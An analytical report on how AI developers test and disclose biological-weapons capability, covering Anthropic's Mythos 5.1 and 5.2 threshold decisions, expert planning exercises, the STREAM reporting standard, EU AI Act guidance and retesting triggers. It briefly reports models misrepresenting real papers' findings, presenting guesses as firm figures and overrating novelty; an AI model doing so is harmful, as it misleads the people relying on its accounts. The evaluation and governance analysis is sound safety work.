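Anthropic also ran a harmless planning exercise with an outside company, Frontier Design Group. Five biologists with PhDs were each paired with an expert in using language models and given 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

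This is the most worrying result in the assessment, because CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace scarce expertise. Frontier Design Group and Anthropic both concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. But the exercise had no teams without the model, so it can't show how much of this was due to Claude. Specialists in plant disease are also not necessarily among the best in the world. And with only five teams, the two specialist teams would take the top two places 10% of the time even if expertise made no difference.

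Anthropic nevertheless placed the model below CB-2 because of four weaknesses that the experts and other participants had found:

- it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new
- it accepted weak questions and made over-optimistic plans
- it sometimes misrepresented the findings of real papers
- it gave guesses as firm figures and ignored practical constraints

This kind of argument can show that a model hasn't reached a threshold. If developing a novel weapon requires original ideas, a model that can't supply them can't replace the specialist who would. The lack of new ideas is the most convincing of the four weaknesses because it remained even when people kept trying to overcome it.

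The other three are less convincing for a well-resourced team, which may well include scientists who can catch a misread paper or an unrealistic figure. These mistakes would slow such a team down but might not stop it. They would hold back a novice much more, but CB-2 does not describe a novice.

Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in the refusal-free snapshot the experts tested than in the final model, though it found similar ones in both. The experts may therefore have underestimated the final model, and Anthropic accepts that this modestly reduces its confidence.

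Its response was to leave the model below CB-2 but give it wider biological safeguards than weaker models such as Claude Opus 5 have. This is a sensible way to handle a score in the gap, because the extra safeguards apply whichever side of the threshold the model is on. But vetted users get Mythos 5.1 with some of those safeguards relaxed, so the judgement about the model's ability matters more in their case.

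### The outside review and Claude Mythos 5.2

The outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed with the conclusion but criticised its reliance on the subjective judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts. They also noted that Anthropic had apparently added no new automated test for CB-2 since late May, and thought this level of evaluation would be too shallow for stronger models.

Their complaint that Anthropic disclosed no third-party assessment is right about the overall conclusion, but outsiders did contribute evidence. Frontier Design Group helped run the planning exercise, and the company Dyno Therapeutics graded the sequence task. Anthropic disclosed no review in which an outsider saw all the evidence and judged whether the conclusion followed from it.

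Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new system card's account of a planning exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Sixteen participants gave their views on each scenario, compared with nine in the exercise for Mythos 5.1. This partly addresses the complaint about small numbers, although having more participants does not mean having more expert judges.

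Some of the results are more worrying than others. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the Mythos 5.2 plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for the Claude Opus 5.5 plans, so by that measure Mythos 5.2 saves far more time. Yet no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the experts again found that the model overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. Anthropic kept the model below CB-2.

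Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what number would have led to the opposite one. He calls such judgements "a function of vibes". He thinks most of them turn out well, but he is not convinced that this method would detect a sudden advance beforehand. Anthropic should answer his question, for example by stating how many experts would have to rate a model at 4, or how feasible a generalist team's plan would have to be, before it treated the model as having reached CB-2.

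The teams also reported problems with Claude's products and tools that the model may not have caused. A determined user might fix these problems, so evaluators also need to allow for weak elicitation when they interpret the feasibility scores.

### The STREAM reporting standard

A reader can check a decision only if the developer reports how it tested the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues drew up after consulting 23 experts, lists 28 things to report about chemical and biological benchmarks. They fall into six groups:

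- the threat a test relates to, and the results that would count for or against a dangerous ability
- the questions and the marking
- the model version, its safeguards and the elicitation
- the scores and their uncertainty
- the human or other baseline
- the conclusions

The last group is the most useful for judging a decision. It covers the evidence that would prove the conclusion wrong, whether the developer wrote this down before testing, predictions about future scores, the time allowed for interpreting the results, and any notable disagreements about them. A developer that had to report all this would find it harder to explain away an unwelcome score.

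STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer that describes a poor test in full could score higher than one that runs an excellent test but discloses little about it.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who co-wrote STREAM, then compared it with three system cards from spring 2025, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The cards covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of them judged each item separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also sent their findings to the companies for comment.

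Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more cards, and eight were fully met by one or more. No card met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full and stating what would disprove the conclusions. The best-reported test for o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the one for Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. These cards were among the most detailed available, so the typical card was probably worse.

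Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the others. Their comparison is imperfect, because the experts took a harder version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) than the model did.

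OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on the easier single-choice version of the VCT, and its card reported a score of 59% for both. On the full test, SecureBio measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement, and a reader who didn't know about the difference in format would have had no reason to suspect one.

STREAM's first version covers only benchmarks, apart from preliminary guidance on trials with people. That scope was a reasonable start in 2025, when low benchmark scores could still settle some questions, but it fits the Mythos 5.1 decision less well. Anthropic reports the levels, versions, budgets and number of attempts for its automated CB-2 tests in some detail, yet those tests didn't decide the outcome. The standard now needs equally specific requirements for reporting expert judgement, such as the number of experts, the hours they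 worked and how far they agreed.

### Comparing developers under EU rules

Even complete reports may be hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The EU's Code of Practice leaves them considerable discretion over all three, as it does over evaluators' access. The EU AI Office, which oversees the rules, therefore can't easily tell whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's or was only measured differently.

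GovAI wants developers to report biological uplift in a standard format. A regulator would then not have to compare one company's percentage-point difference with another's ratio. Two trials still wouldn't be comparable, though, if one used biology graduates and the other used people who had never studied biology.

Another recommendation is to link each capability threshold to a named response. This would help most in cases like Mythos 5.1, where the developer adds safeguards without declaring that the model has crossed a threshold. Regulators could then see which safeguards each threshold required, and which the developer had added by choice and might later remove.

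The other three priorities concern the period after the capability tests. GovAI recommends that developers assess the risks of trusted-access programmes, report how well their safeguards withstand misuse, and set up procedures for monitoring and reporting biological incidents. It observes that evaluations have concentrated on the standard public product. This leaves a gap, because the most capable biological models now often go to vetted users first. Some of the nine recommendations depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code.

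### Evidence that has to stay private

*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers leave hazardous details out of their reports but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Reed and colleagues gave companies credit for details withheld for security reasons if there was such a statement. They also point out that one example question, with the sensitive parts blacked out, can show what kind of ability a test measures without compromising the test. Anthropic's card for Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or only recalling facts.

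A statement from outside reviewers is much more useful if it specifies what they checked. They may have confirmed that the withheld text matches its public description, that the company was right to withhold it, or that the evidence supports the conclusion. Saying that they "reviewed" the evidence could mean any of these, but only the last helps readers judge whether to trust the decision.

Developers could also give an outside body their decision rule before testing begins. If the rule is too sensitive to publish, that body can still report afterwards whether the company followed it. This would answer much of Mowshowitz's question about what number would have triggered CB-2, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

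Without any of this, a reader can still judge how well the public evidence supports the decision. If the automated scores are high and the conclusion depends on a few experts' unpublished opinions, the decision may still be correct, but it deserves less confidence than one based on a low score in a well-described test.

### When to test again

A decision is valid only for the model, the safeguards and the users that the developer assessed. Different changes call for different tests.

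| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A more capable model, or extra training in biology | ability, including trials or expert work near a threshold |
| Better tools, scaffolds or prompting methods | ability on long tasks |
| New or loosened filters | safeguards, with both harmful and harmless requests |
| A new group of users or route of access | the safeguards those users meet |
| Serious misuse of a model | ability and safeguards for that kind of misuse |
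| A revised threshold | the earlier conclusion, and the model if the threshold is now lower |

The most obvious reason to test again is that a new model is more capable, but developers have to decide how much more capable it must be. Anthropic may leave out expensive work such as uplift trials for a model that doesn't advance the frontier. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 has two headings for biological results, both for automated tests, whereas its card for Mythos Preview also has sections on expert red-teaming and two uplift trials. Leaving out such work is a fair way to save experts' time, provided the developer measures progress from the last model it assessed in full. If each release is 10% better than the one before, a rule that requires full tests after a 30% jump between releases will never apply, even though three releases add up to a 33% improvement.

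Developers that loosen a model's filters need to test its safeguards again, even if the model is unchanged. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. If the old filter had blocked 1,000 requests a day, the new one would let about 850 of them through. Nearly all of these would benefit researchers, but if 1% were dangerous, the model would answer eight or nine more dangerous requests a day.

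Evidence of real misuse can show that testers have focused on the wrong models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. With one exception, the misuse cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more powerful Fable and Mythos models. Attackers may use whatever is cheap and easy to get, so a developer that retests only its newest model could miss a problem with an older one.

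Regular reassessment covers changes that nobody has noticed, such as the long failure of Anthropic's filters on its contractor platforms. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company publishes its risk reports every three to six months. Only ten weeks separated Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, so a report on that schedule can easily miss a whole model. Regular reassessment therefore has to supplement tests of each release.

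Waiting until release to test a model can also be too late. The same article describes Model 2, which is more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has no plans to release it. Staff may still use such a model, and someone could steal it, so the developer should test the model's abilities when training ends or internal use begins, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.
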